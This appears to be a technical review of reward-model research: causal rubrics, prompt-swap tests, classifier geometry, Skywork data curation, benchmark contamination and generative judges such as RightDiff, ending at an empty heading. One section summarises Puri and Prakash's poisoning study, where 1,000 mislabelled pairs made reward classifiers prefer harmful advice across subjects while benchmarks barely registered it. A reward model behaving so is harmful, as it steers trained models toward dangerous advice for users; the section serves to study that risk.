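Borrowed answers provide only coarse contrasts, because they differ from the right answer in almost every way. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents CROME, a method that adds finer ones. A language model lists the qualities that should decide the verdict, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the chosen answer of a new preference pair. CROME also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties, so nobody has to list the misleading features in advance.

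Srivastava and colleagues report that CROME raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. Its causal graph separates good reasons for a preference from bad ones. This differs from separating how well an answer fits the prompt from how appealing it is on its own, because a good reason can apply regardless of the prompt. A false statement, for example, can make an answer worse under almost any prompt. A reward model that gets better at spotting factual errors can therefore become more accurate without becoming more sensitive to the prompt.

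### Recovering the prompt from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to measure directly how well an answer fits its prompt. They reason that an answer which does what the prompt asked should reveal the prompt. They collected 20,000 prompts with four answers each and trained a simple decoder to predict the embedding of the prompt from features of an answer. The four answers respond to the same prompt but differ in style, so the influence of style should average out. The decoder's squared error, written e(x, y) here, is low when the answer reveals the prompt well.

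The method adds the difference in error to the score gap d during training:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−[d + k × (e(x, chosen) − e(x, rejected))]))

The constant k sets how strong the effect is. If the chosen answer reveals the prompt better than the rejected one, the added term is negative and the gap must be wider to reach the same loss. In the worked example, where polish alone gives a gap of 2, an added term of −1 would raise the factor 1 − p from 0.12 to 0.27. If the chosen answer reveals the prompt less well, the factor shrinks and the pair changes the model less. In theory, the loss is lowest when the new score equals the ordinary score minus k × e(x, y), which penalises answers that don't reveal the prompt.

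Safety is an awkward case for this method because a refusal can be the right answer to a harmful request even though it may reveal little about that request. Lu and colleagues therefore switched off the extra term when the chosen answer's error was much larger than the rejected answer's.

In tests, the decoder picked the original answer over a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it picked the chosen answer over the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, which is close to chance. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the decoder adds information that human labels lack. The result also supports the claim that ordinary pairs hold few contrasts in topic, since both answers reveal the prompt about equally well. But a measure of this kind may barely distinguish the cyan and red answers from Shen and colleagues' benchmark, because both reveal a question about primary colours.

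### Why higher benchmark scores don't identify the cause

Lu and colleagues report that their method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.22% to 86.83% for a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with nine billion weights. Liu and colleagues used the same base model, and their average rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Lu and colleagues also retrained a model with mismatched answers, using 70,000 of the 700,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each section of the benchmark:

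| Experiment | Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ordinary | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | mismatched answers added | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 |
| Lu and colleagues | ordinary | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 |
| Lu and colleagues | mismatched answers added | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 |
| Lu and colleagues | penalty for hidden intent | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 |

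Mismatched answers raised safety by 5 points and lowered reasoning by 4 in the original experiment. In the repeat, they lowered safety by 9 and raised reasoning by 9. The repeat used less data and a model that scores each answer separately, whereas the original model read both answers together. Even so, a remedy that worked only by restoring attention to the prompt should not have opposite effects in the two experiments. Chat Hard, which contains the LLMBar pairs, is the only section that improved with every remedy in the table.

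The 3.6-point gain from the intent penalty comes mostly from the reasoning section. Based on the number of pairs in each section, the penalised model got about 100 more pairs right in reasoning and 25 more in Chat Hard, but fewer in the other two sections, for a net gain of about 108. RewardBench's reasoning pairs compare correct code or mathematics with flawed attempts at the same problem, so errors there are unlikely to come from neglecting the topic. On the same data, using mismatched answers gave 85.93%, less than a point below the penalised model.

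Even the gain on Chat Hard has more than one possible cause. In the worked example, the reward model would start choosing the plain, fitting answer if fit counted for 3 instead of 1, or if polish counted for 0.5 instead of 2. Only the first change makes the model more sensitive to the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that their added examples balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, so their model may simply have stopped scoring long answers higher. It also trained on more than three times as many examples as the ordinary model. A fairer control would have added as many new pairs without any mismatched prompts.

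Lu and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They had a language model write two longer versions of good answers, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly. For a question about why the Kardashians are famous, the drifting version ends with a question about how such fame reflects society's values. The ordinary reward model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, so on balance it did not penalize drifting. With the intent penalty, the figure was 64.2%. This fits the idea that ordinary training gives too little weight to how well an answer fits the prompt, but the two versions also differ in wording, which may affect their appeal.

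### Swapping prompts while the answers stay fixed

The way to remove that doubt is to keep the answers fixed and change the prompt. Take two prompts, A and B, with answers a and b, and compare the score gap under each prompt:

[s(A, a) − s(A, b)] − [s(B, a) − s(B, b)]

The appeal of each answer is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does any term that depends only on the prompt, leaving only fit. In the earlier colour example, the cyan answer led by 0.5 under the subtractive question and trailed by 0.6 under the additive one, so the result is 1.1. It would be zero for a scorer that ignored the prompt. If a remedy works by increasing sensitivity to the prompt, this number should grow relative to the differences in appeal.

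Deleting the prompt can be a misleading test of whether a reward model neglects it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems and learn from labels of right and wrong, not from preference pairs. A Llama model with one billion weights averaged 24.8% accuracy on four sets of problems with a single attempt. Accuracy rose to 35.2% when a reward model chose the best of eight attempts, and was still 32.2% when the reward model saw the solutions without the question. That result alone would look like strong evidence of neglect, but when the solutions were paired with a question from a different problem, accuracy fell to 24.0%, no better than with a single attempt.

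A scorer that ignored the prompt would have made the same choices in all three conditions. Deletion probably did so little harm because a worked solution repeats much of the problem, so the reward model can check the solution against itself. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models reward consistency more than they assess whether a solution answers the question. Even so, the models could be very sensitive to small changes in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, replacing the numbers in a question with random ones changed one model's scores more than pairing the solution with an entirely different question did.

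Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) provide the strongest evidence on reward models that judge general helpfulness. In *Poolwise*, they rescored each answer in a public test set under four random prompts taken from other answers. For the seven classifier reward models in their main comparison, answers scored highest under their own prompt 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average.

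Scores for different prompts have no common scale, so the researchers checked these swaps by replacing every answer with the same polite stock reply. The original prompt then won 19% to 21% of the time, as expected by chance. In a statistical model of all the scores, the match between an answer and its own prompt had 4 to 18 times the effect of the choice of answer. When prompts are mismatched at random, then, an answer's fit to the prompt affects its score far more than its general appeal does, which is the reverse of the worked example.

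Ordinary preference training is enough to produce this sensitivity. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained classifiers from a language model with 1.7 billion weights, using the Bradley-Terry loss on 6,667 pairs that included no mismatched answers. A wrong prompt still lowered the scores by about two standard deviations, much more than the gradient argument would suggest. A plausible reason is that the language model had already learned how replies relate to requests before preference training, so even a weak training signal was enough to bring this knowledge into the score. Training the same model to predict people's ratings of each answer raised the penalty to about 2.8 standard deviations.

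These models therefore don't ignore the prompt entirely, but a weaker version of the view could still be true. An answer's fit can decline gradually as the prompt moves away from the one it was written for. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used prompts that asked for something else on a related task, the penalty was smaller for six of the seven models. ArmoRM's fell from 3.7 standard deviations to 1.9. For two models, part of this smaller penalty remained with the stock reply, so the answer's fit can't explain all of it.

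A neighbouring prompt may differ by only one word or condition, so an answer written for it could fit the original prompt nearly as well as the correct answer does, and score higher if it is more polished. The low scores on LLMBar's Neighbor subset suggest this. The swaps in *Poolwise* can't confirm it, because they never compare the answer with a more polished one. Testing it would require pairs of neighbouring prompts, with both answers scored under both prompts and the polish of each answer varied separately.

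## The view that classifiers can learn fine distinctions from better comparisons

A reward model may overlook a small change in the request because its training never required it to notice one. In many preference pairs the better answer also looks better, some labels are wrong, and whole kinds of request may be missing. On this view, the classifier design is adequate and developers should focus on improving the comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trace the weakness of open reward models mainly to datasets that are narrow, labelled by machine or poorly checked, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

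The design looks too simple for the task because it computes the score with a single weighted sum. Whether that sum limits accuracy depends partly on the geometry of the features being summed.

### What the output layer can separate

In that sum, w · h + b, the list h at the final token is also called the hidden representation. For two answers to the same prompt, b cancels and the score gap is:

d = w · (h₁ − h₂)

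A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A cosine never exceeds 1, so:

|d| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

The double bars stand for length. The score gap is at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between the two representations. If the language model gives both answers the same representation, the gap is zero whatever the weights are.

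Suppose the weight vector w has length 1 and the representations of the two answers lie 2 apart. If w points along the line between them, the gap in reward is 2 and the better answer has a 0.88 probability of being preferred. At 60 degrees to that line, the gap is 1 and the probability is 0.73. At a right angle, the gap is zero, even though the language model represents the two answers differently. Training must find a single direction for w that works across all pairs. It can also move the representations, because it usually adjusts the whole language model. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap, so even a small gap is enough if the better answer consistently scores higher.

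Neighbouring prompts add a condition. With prompts A and B and answers a and b, the earlier measure of fit, which compares the score gap under the two prompts, becomes:

w · [h(A, a) − h(A, b) − h(B, a) + h(B, b)]

If each representation were the sum of one list of numbers for the prompt and another for the answer, the four terms would cancel exactly. No weights could then rank the cyan answer above the other answer for the subtractive question and below it for the additive one. The language model therefore has to combine the question and the answer before the output layer. Whether it does so depends on what it has learned, and a more sophisticated output layer would not substitute for that.

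A chat model that replies with only "A" or "B" compares the dot products of h with the two tokens' weight vectors, so the difference between those products obeys the same bound.

### Small differences that classifiers do detect

RewardBench's reasoning section shows how precise a classifier can be. It includes 984 pairs of computer programs, 164 in each of six languages, with one correct program and one buggy program in each pair. According to Lambert and colleagues, the two often differ by only one or two tokens. The section also has 447 mathematics problems. ArmoRM scored 97.3% overall. Because code and mathematics count equally, it must have ranked at least 94.6% of the code pairs correctly, even if its mathematics score was perfect.

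The code pairs are better evidence than the mathematics pairs. In the mathematics pairs, a person wrote the right solution and a language model wrote the wrong one, so a difference in style could reveal which solution is right. In the code pairs, the representation at the last token has to reflect a tiny change earlier in the text.

But a bug is often visible without knowing exactly what the prompt asked for. ArmoRM scores 67.9% on LLMBar's Neighbor subset, where the right answer depends on the prompt, which shows that a model trained to detect small differences between answers can still miss small differences between prompts.

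A synthetic experiment comes closer to the second kind of precision. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that each describe a network of points and connections. An answer lists the points in some order, and it is right if that order traces a closed loop along existing connections. The same order can be right for one network and wrong for another, so a scorer that ignores the prompt should do no better than chance. A classifier built on a language model with one billion weights ranked 98.0% of new pairs correctly, without writing out any steps. The task is narrow, and the training pairs matched it closely. A wrong order may also break the loop in several places, which would make it easier to spot than one changed word. Still, the result shows that a single weighted sum can express a judgement that depends on details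 of the prompt.

### How one comparison affects other answers

Razin and colleagues designed their study to explain why classifiers, which they call explicit reward models, often judge new answers better than implicit ones do. Both kinds can start from the same language model and use the same pairs and the same loss. The researchers worked out how one training step on one pair changes the score of some other answer y′ to a prompt x′. For a classifier whose representations stay fixed, the change is:

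η × (1 − p) × h(x′, y′) · [h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected)]

Here η is the step size and p is the probability that the model gives to the pair's label. The other answer's score rises if its representation aligns more closely with the chosen answer's than with the rejected answer's. Its wording matters only through that representation, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer tends to gain as well.

In an implicit model, the score depends on the probability of each token, and making one token more likely makes others less likely in the same position. For example, if training makes "Certainly" more likely as an opening, it makes "Of course" less likely. The formula for the implicit model therefore contains a term for every pair of tokens in the two answers. This term can be negative where the tokens differ, so raising the score of a chosen answer can lower the score of a paraphrase.

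Razin and colleagues also proved a result for an extreme case in which representations are fixed and answers are one token long. In this case, an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens absent from its training pairs, no matter how long it trains, but a classifier can rank those tokens correctly if the representations are suitably arranged.

To test the prediction, they trained both kinds of model to score answers that agree with a statement higher than answers that disagree. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the classifiers' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, meaning the implicit models almost always scored the wrong answer higher.

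Larger experiments used six language models with between one and eight billion weights, and trained all the weights. The table gives average pairwise accuracy in per cent:

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Classifier | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
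| Mathematics | New pairs from the same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | RewardBench's mathematics pairs | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The classifiers did better than the implicit models when the wording changed. But when the subject changed, from general chat in training to mathematics and code in testing, the implicit models scored ten points higher. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

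The last row is the best evidence here that narrow training data is to blame. Classifiers that ranked nearly every mathematics pair correctly did no better than chance on chat and code. Classifiers of the same design reached 75% on chat when trained on chat pairs from the same language models, so the difference came from the comparisons.

The formula also shows a problem that better data may not fix. A classifier scores a paraphrase well because its representation is close to the original's. An answer with one wrong condition may be just as close, in which case it scores well too. For the classifier to ignore rewording but notice a changed condition, the language model has to place paraphrases near each other and the flawed answer farther away. The experiments with paraphrases test only whether paraphrases are placed near each other.

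### Choosing 80,000 pairs

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at Skywork AI tested the data explanation directly. They cut about 378,000 public pairs to about 80,000. About 93% of the larger set came from Magpie, a group of datasets in which language models wrote both prompts and answers, and ArmoRM's scores determined which answer was labeled as chosen. The researchers ranked the Magpie pairs by the average score of their two answers, then kept the top 30% in mathematics and in code and the top 10% of the rest.

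The final set also has 7,221 pairs with human ratings, 6,709 pairs about safety, and 8,504 pairs from the OffsetBias collection. In OffsetBias, capable language models wrote rejected answers that look well formed but contain specific errors, so polish is a less reliable sign of quality than usual.

The researchers then trained classifiers from two language models on three sets of pairs. The first set was an existing public mixture of about 700,000. Accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent, was:

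| Training pairs | 8B model, Chat Hard | 8B model, average | 27B model, Chat Hard | 27B model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 67.3 | 86.9 | 71.7 | 88.1 |
| 378,000 | 84.5 | 91.8 | 87.5 | 92.6 |
| 80,000 | 87.3 | 92.5 | 91.4 | 93.8 |

The smallest set gave the best results, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the pairs matters more than their number. But most of the gain came from changing the sources. On Chat Hard, the 8B model gained 17.2 points from the switch to the 378,000 pairs and only 2.8 more from filtering them. Only the filtering step kept the sources the same, and its results show that about four-fifths of the pairs were unnecessary or slightly harmful.

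Harder pairs were not always better for training. Training on all the adversarial safety examples reduced general accuracy by more than it improved safety. The researchers therefore kept only the examples that an earlier version of the model already ranked correctly, which improved safety with almost no loss of general accuracy.

They also replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with seven alternatives, most of them meant to widen the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. None beat Bradley-Terry's average of 93.8%, and the largest gain on Chat Hard was only 0.4 points, so changing the loss did far less for accuracy than changing the pairs. The worst alternative, which averaged 87.6%, pushes the scores of all chosen answers above zero and those of all rejected answers below it. This requires a common scale across prompts, which preference pairs don't provide.

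### Overlap with the test prompts

A high score on Chat Hard means less if the training set included test prompts. Chat Hard consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, and some of LLMBar's prompts come from Alpaca, a widely reused training set. RewardBench's maintainers warned the Skywork researchers that about 5,000 of their Magpie prompts might match test prompts. A script that looks for long runs of shared words found 5,402 prompts in the training set that matched a total of 673 test prompts.

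Liu and colleagues removed the matching Magpie Ultra prompts, the main source of the overlap, and retrained the models. The 8B model's Chat Hard score rose from 87.3% to 88.4% and the 27B model's fell from 91.4% to 89.9%, while both models' average scores rose by about half a point. Removing the remaining matches changed almost nothing. The 700,000-pair mixture had 15,349 matching prompts but gave the worst results of the three sets, so shared prompts are a poor explanation for Skywork's gains.

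Even without any shared text, a benchmark can influence a model if developers try many filters and keep those that raise the score. After the release, further filtering took the 27B model to 96.8% on RewardBench. Liu and colleagues did not release that version, partly because they couldn't tell whether the score reflected overfitting. The 2025 paper gives some support for their caution, since across 31 open reward models, a rise from about 80% to more than 90% on RewardBench brought no consistent improvement on newer benchmarks.

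### From 80,000 pairs to 26 million

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. In each round, the researchers trained a classifier and looked for human-checked pairs that it ranked wrongly or with little confidence. They then searched the unchecked pool for similar pairs and had language models label them, using human-labelled examples as a guide.

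For each pair that the classifier ranked wrongly, the search fetched eight similar pairs. For each pair ranked correctly with probability p, it fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a pair at p = 0.95 added one new pair and a pair at p = 0.6 added four. The training loss already gives more weight to the hard pairs in the training set, and the search adds more of them.

The second stage used no human labour. A pair stayed in the set if the classifier's prediction matched its label, and language models resolved many of the mismatches. Another classifier, trained only on human-checked labels, helped screen the pool.

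In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model. With curation, accuracy kept rising as the dataset grew. A sample of about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of that version, was enough for a classifier with 8 billion weights to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion, on the average of six benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues also put discarded pairs back with their labels reversed, and accuracy improved again. If the discarded labels had been random, reversing them should not have helped, so many were probably wrong. The team didn't check these pairs by hand and warns that they may contain noise.

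How people check a pair matters as well. In one experiment, annotators judged three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions, starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0% across benchmarks:

| What the annotators had | Average after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of what the request called for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

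The three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so the first gain may not reflect a real improvement. In a separate test, the gain was only 0.1 when language models did the checking without human examples. A classifier can learn a fine distinction from a label only if the annotator noticed it. Annotators who don't verify a figure will often choose the more fluent answer, and training then rewards fluency.

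### The same pairs on different language models

The data can't fully explain how well a classifier performs, because the same 26 million pairs gave different results on different language models. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.8% and the one built on Qwen3 8B scored 79.3%. We would expect this from the geometry, since a classifier can only learn distinctions that its language model represents or can learn to represent.

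Malik and colleagues varied the language model and the data separately, in 120 training runs for RewardBench 2. One set of pairs was Skywork's 80,000. The other was the Tulu mixture, with 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. Two parts of the benchmark bear on small differences. In Focus, a language model slightly rewrites a user's request, and the three wrong answers respond to rewritten versions. In Precise Instruction Following, the request includes a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u, that only the right answer obeys. The table gives best-of-four accuracy in per cent for the best run of each combination:

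| Language model (7–8B) | Focus, Tulu pairs | Focus, Skywork pairs | Precise, Tulu pairs | Precise, Skywork pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT | 71.3 | 93.7 | 35.6 | 37.5 |
| Tulu 3 DPO | 72.3 | 89.3 | 33.1 | 39.4 |
| Tulu 3 RL | 72.5 | 86.3 | 35.0 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 76.0 | 83.4 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 76.2 | 92.3 | 45.0 | 38.1 |

The first three rows are successive stages of one chat model. With every language model, classifiers trained on the Skywork pairs scored 7 to 22 points higher on Focus than those trained on the Tulu pairs, although there were fewer than a third as many Skywork pairs. This is the clearest evidence that better comparisons can teach a classifier to reject a good answer to a slightly different request. The experiment doesn't show which of Skywork's sources caused the improvement.

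The Skywork pairs helped with some distinctions but lowered accuracy on factual errors by 9 to 13 points. Training on both sets recovered most of the loss. With Tulu 3 SFT, the combination scored 73.3% on factual errors and 88.9% on Focus.

Neither set helped much with precise constraints. This part has only 160 items and a margin of error of seven or eight points, so most of the differences in the last two columns could be chance. Perhaps neither set has enough pairs in which a constraint determines which answer is better, or perhaps the representation at the last token doesn't record whether an answer has avoided a letter. One could test the second explanation by freezing the language model and fitting a new output layer to pairs that differ only in whether they obey the constraint. If the new layer failed on fresh pairs, the representations would lack the information in a form that a weighted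 sum can use. The best model trained only on the curated Skywork-Reward-V2 pairs reached 66% on this part, which suggests that some of the trouble lay in the data.

The language model's earlier training also affected accuracy. With both sets of pairs, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.9% when it started from the version without chat training and 72.8% when it started from the chat version. In mathematics, classifiers built on a 7B Qwen model did slightly better than the best 70B classifier, which is consistent with Qwen's own strength in the subject.

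Better pairs helped more than longer training. Earlier work on RRM had found a single pass through the data best, but Malik and colleagues found that another pass sometimes helped. When they trained Tulu 3 SFT on the Tulu pairs, the average score was 60.0% after one pass, 63.5% after two and 61.9% after three. At a higher learning rate, it fell with every extra pass. One pass over the Skywork pairs gave 65.6%.

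### A thousand pairs that reversed a preference

If a modest number of good pairs can improve a reward model, a similar number of bad ones can presumably corrupt it. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained each of two 8B classifiers from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series on 1,000 pairs of answers giving medical or financial advice. The labels favoured plausible but harmful answers over sound ones of similar length and tone. Puri and Prakash then tested the classifiers on 799 new pairs, written by a different language model, about eight subjects that included law, careers and home repairs.

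Before the extra training, neither classifier preferred the harmful answer in any pair. Afterwards they preferred it in 88% to 98% of pairs, mostly on subjects that the training had not covered. Researchers call this spread of effects from narrow training on harmful examples emergent misalignment, and earlier studies had found it in chat models.

The same 1,000 pairs had less effect on the chat models the classifiers came from. The Llama chat model's preference for harmful answers rose from 25% to between 54% and 71%, and the Qwen model's from 23% to between 30% and 47%. The comparison is rough because Puri and Prakash measured the chat models by the average log-probability of each answer's tokens, and those models started from a higher level. Both classifiers also came from one developer, and nearly every configuration was run only once.

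A standard benchmark would barely have revealed the change. The Llama classifier's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by about five points. Its score on Focus, which measures whether an answer addresses the request, fell by about one, even though the classifier now preferred dangerous advice. Its score on the safety section fell by only 7 to 11 points, so the training had not produced a general preference for harmful answers.

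The researchers also measured what changed inside the Llama classifier. The output layer's weight vector turned by less than half a degree, but the angle between the representations of sound and harmful answers shrank from 27.6 degrees to 3.5. For vectors of equal length, this cuts the distance between them to about an eighth and lowers the largest possible score gap by the same factor.

The narrowing alone didn't reverse the preference. Puri and Prakash trained a control model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. Its representations moved almost as close together, and its average gap fell from 37 to 3, but it still scored the sound answer higher in about 90% of pairs. In the model trained on harmful labels, the representations also rotated slightly, enough to give the harmful answer the higher score.

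The original classifier already separated sound advice from harmful advice by a wide margin, so the new labels on the 1,000 pairs only had to reverse which kind ranked higher. Teaching a classifier to notice one changed word in a request could take many more pairs if its language model barely separates the two answers to begin with.

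## The view that a judge must write out its comparison

Better pairs can teach a classifier many distinctions, but each new kind of requirement may need its own pairs. Another explanation for the errors is that a classifier must score answers without writing out its reasoning. On this view, a reliable judge first writes down what the request requires and then compares the answers against it.

### The case against a single pass

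A classifier reads the prompt and answer once and outputs only a number, so every check has to fit within the language model's fixed stack of layers. A judge that writes can put the result of one step into the text and use it in the next. If a user requests exactly five cities in alphabetical order, none of them in France, the judge can count the cities, then check their order, then identify each city's country.

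A classifier also scores each answer without seeing the other. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RIGHTDIFF* that a preference often depends on a few differences between two answers, which a judge can find only by examining both. LLMBar's two answers about the surface area of a cube are "96" and the formula. The question of whether the user wanted a number is clearer when a judge sees both answers than when it sees only the formula.

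When a judge gives only a single score, an appealing answer can also make up for breaking one of the prompt's conditions, whereas a judge with a written list of conditions can reject an answer for breaking just one.

Classifiers can check some requirements without writing out a comparison, as Razin and colleagues' closed-loop experiment and the Skywork-trained classifiers' results on Focus show. A classifier with a fixed number of layers must fail on a long enough chain of steps, but noticing that a formula is not a number takes few steps. A more plausible version of the view is that writing helps a judge apply requirements that its training pairs never covered.

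### From verifiers to judges that reason

*Generative Verifiers* (2024), from researchers at Google, lets the model write a rationale first and then uses the probability of a verdict word as the score. Other researchers kept the numerical output layer and added written critiques to its input. According to Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, these critiques first came from a separate language model, and later reward models learned to write their own by imitating a stronger model or training on a filtered selection of their own critiques.

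Researchers then trained judges by reinforcement learning, following the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes one such judge, RM-R1, which derives criteria and then evaluates the answers by them.

Longer reasoning seems to help some judgements much more than others. *RM-R1* (2025) trained judges of three sizes, each from both an ordinary Qwen chat model and a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It tested them on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and varies how polished each looks. Starting from the reasoning model raised accuracy in mathematics by 12 to 17 points but lowered it in chat by 1 to 4. The chat section has only 129 prompts, so the drop may be chance, but the results show no sign of a gain. A judge can work through the steps of a mathematical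 solution, while a chat answer may be wrong because of a single fact or condition.

### What helped GPT-4 on LLMBar

Judges trained in different ways differ in many respects besides whether they write out a comparison. Zeng and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its instructions, running GPT-4 on LLMBar with nine prompts. The plain prompt asked for a verdict without an explanation. The other eight added general rules, such as prioritizing whether an answer honestly carries out the instruction.

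One of the eight also asked for concise reasoning before the verdict. Another had GPT-4 first write criteria for a good answer to that particular instruction, and another had it first write its own answer for reference. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the four adversarial subsets, where the wrong answer tends to look better:

| Prompt | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
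| Plain | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| Rules | 78.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| Rules and step-by-step reasoning | 75.0 | 83.2 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Rules and own criteria | 83.2 | 89.7 | 73.4 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Rules and own answer | 80.6 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Rules, own criteria and own answer | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 |

The rules alone raised the average from 73.1% to 80.8%, although GPT-4 still wrote only its verdict. Much of the original error therefore occurred because GPT-4 could identify which answer followed the instruction but hadn't treated that as decisive.

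Adding step-by-step reasoning to the rules lowered the average to 76.6%, with a drop in every subset. The average drop was about 12 of the 319 pairs, which is stronger evidence that reasoning didn't help than that it did harm. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the written reasoning often favoured the better-looking answer more strongly. With Falcon-180B-Chat, an open model, the reasoned verdicts were nearly useless, because only 12% stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

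Having the judge write criteria and a reference answer raised average accuracy to 82.8%, two points above the rules alone. The gain on Neighbor was larger, 6.7 points, because the wrong answers there are good replies to similar requests. On GPTOut, where there is usually no similar request, accuracy fell by 5.4 points, a difference of two or three pairs. Stating what the instruction required therefore helped, though reasoning as such did not, and it helped mainly against errors caused by similar prompts.

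Criteria are also text written before the verdict, so the benefit must depend on what the judge writes and when. GPT-4 wrote its criteria and reference answer from the instruction before comparing the answers, so a polished answer couldn't influence them. It wrote its step-by-step reasoning after seeing both answers. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4 scored about 12 points below the 95% agreement between human experts on these subsets.

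### How RightDiff compares two answers

Criteria written from the request alone may miss the point on which the answers differ. RightDiff, the judge that Chen and colleagues built on Qwen3 models with four and eight billion weights, therefore begins with the differences. It writes its judgement in four stages:

1. It lists up to six differences, quotes both answers for each one, and marks the difference as material or immaterial. Material differences affect correctness, a stated requirement or safety. Length and formatting are normally immaterial unless the request mentions them.
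2. It turns the material differences into two to five rules, each with a test that a reader could apply to one answer alone. Each rule quotes the part of the request that supports it and must not hint at which answer is better. Up to two looser principles can cover matters of taste.
3. It compares the answers under each rule and names a winner or a tie.
4. It weighs these results by importance, without simply counting them, and chooses an answer.

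In the cube example, the first stage should record that one answer gives a number and the other a general formula, and that the formula answer is longer. Only the first difference matters. The resulting rule might be that the answer must state the surface area of the cube described, in which case "96" passes and the formula fails.

Chen and colleagues first had a much larger Qwen model write example judgements. A judge that sees both answers while writing criteria may tailor them to the answer it already prefers, so at the second stage the developers showed the larger model only the request and the list of differences. They also withheld the correct label, and afterwards discarded judgements that reached the wrong verdict or misquoted an answer. They trained the smaller models on 50,000 of these examples. In use, however, RightDiff sees both answers while writing all four stages, so only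 its training keeps the criteria independent of its preference.

Reinforcement learning followed, on 5,000 pairs that the model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. The reward is a product:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (total match score / number of reference points)

The reference points are the material differences and criteria from the larger model's judgement. Another language model compares them with the claims RightDiff wrote and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each claim can match only one reference point, so a vague remark can't be credited more than once. If there are four reference points, only the first four claims count, so listing dozens doesn't raise the score.

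If the four matches score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, their average is 0.6. The judgement's reward is then 0.6 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the reward depended only on the verdict, every correct judgement would receive 1, however poor its evidence.

The larger version of RightDiff scored 82.6% on RewardBench's Chat Hard section and 73.1% on RM-Bench's chat section, the best results in the paper's table. Another generative judge, RubricARROW, came close on Chat Hard with 81.1%. On RewardBench's easier chat section, the larger RightDiff scored 89.4%, well below ArmoRM's 96.9%.

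The table includes only four classifiers and omits some of the strongest. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, which has the same lead author and nearly the same table, lists the 27B Skywork-Reward classifier at 91.4% on Chat Hard. RightDiff's table also omits the Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier built on Qwen3 8B, the same base model as RightDiff's. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists that classifier at 93.7% on RewardBench and 82.6% on RM-Bench overall, against RightDiff's 86.1% and 76.1%. These scores contradict the RightDiff paper's claim that its model surpassed all open reward models. RightDiff used far fewer pairs than the V2 classifier, though, so written comparison may partly make up for a smaller dataset.

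### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

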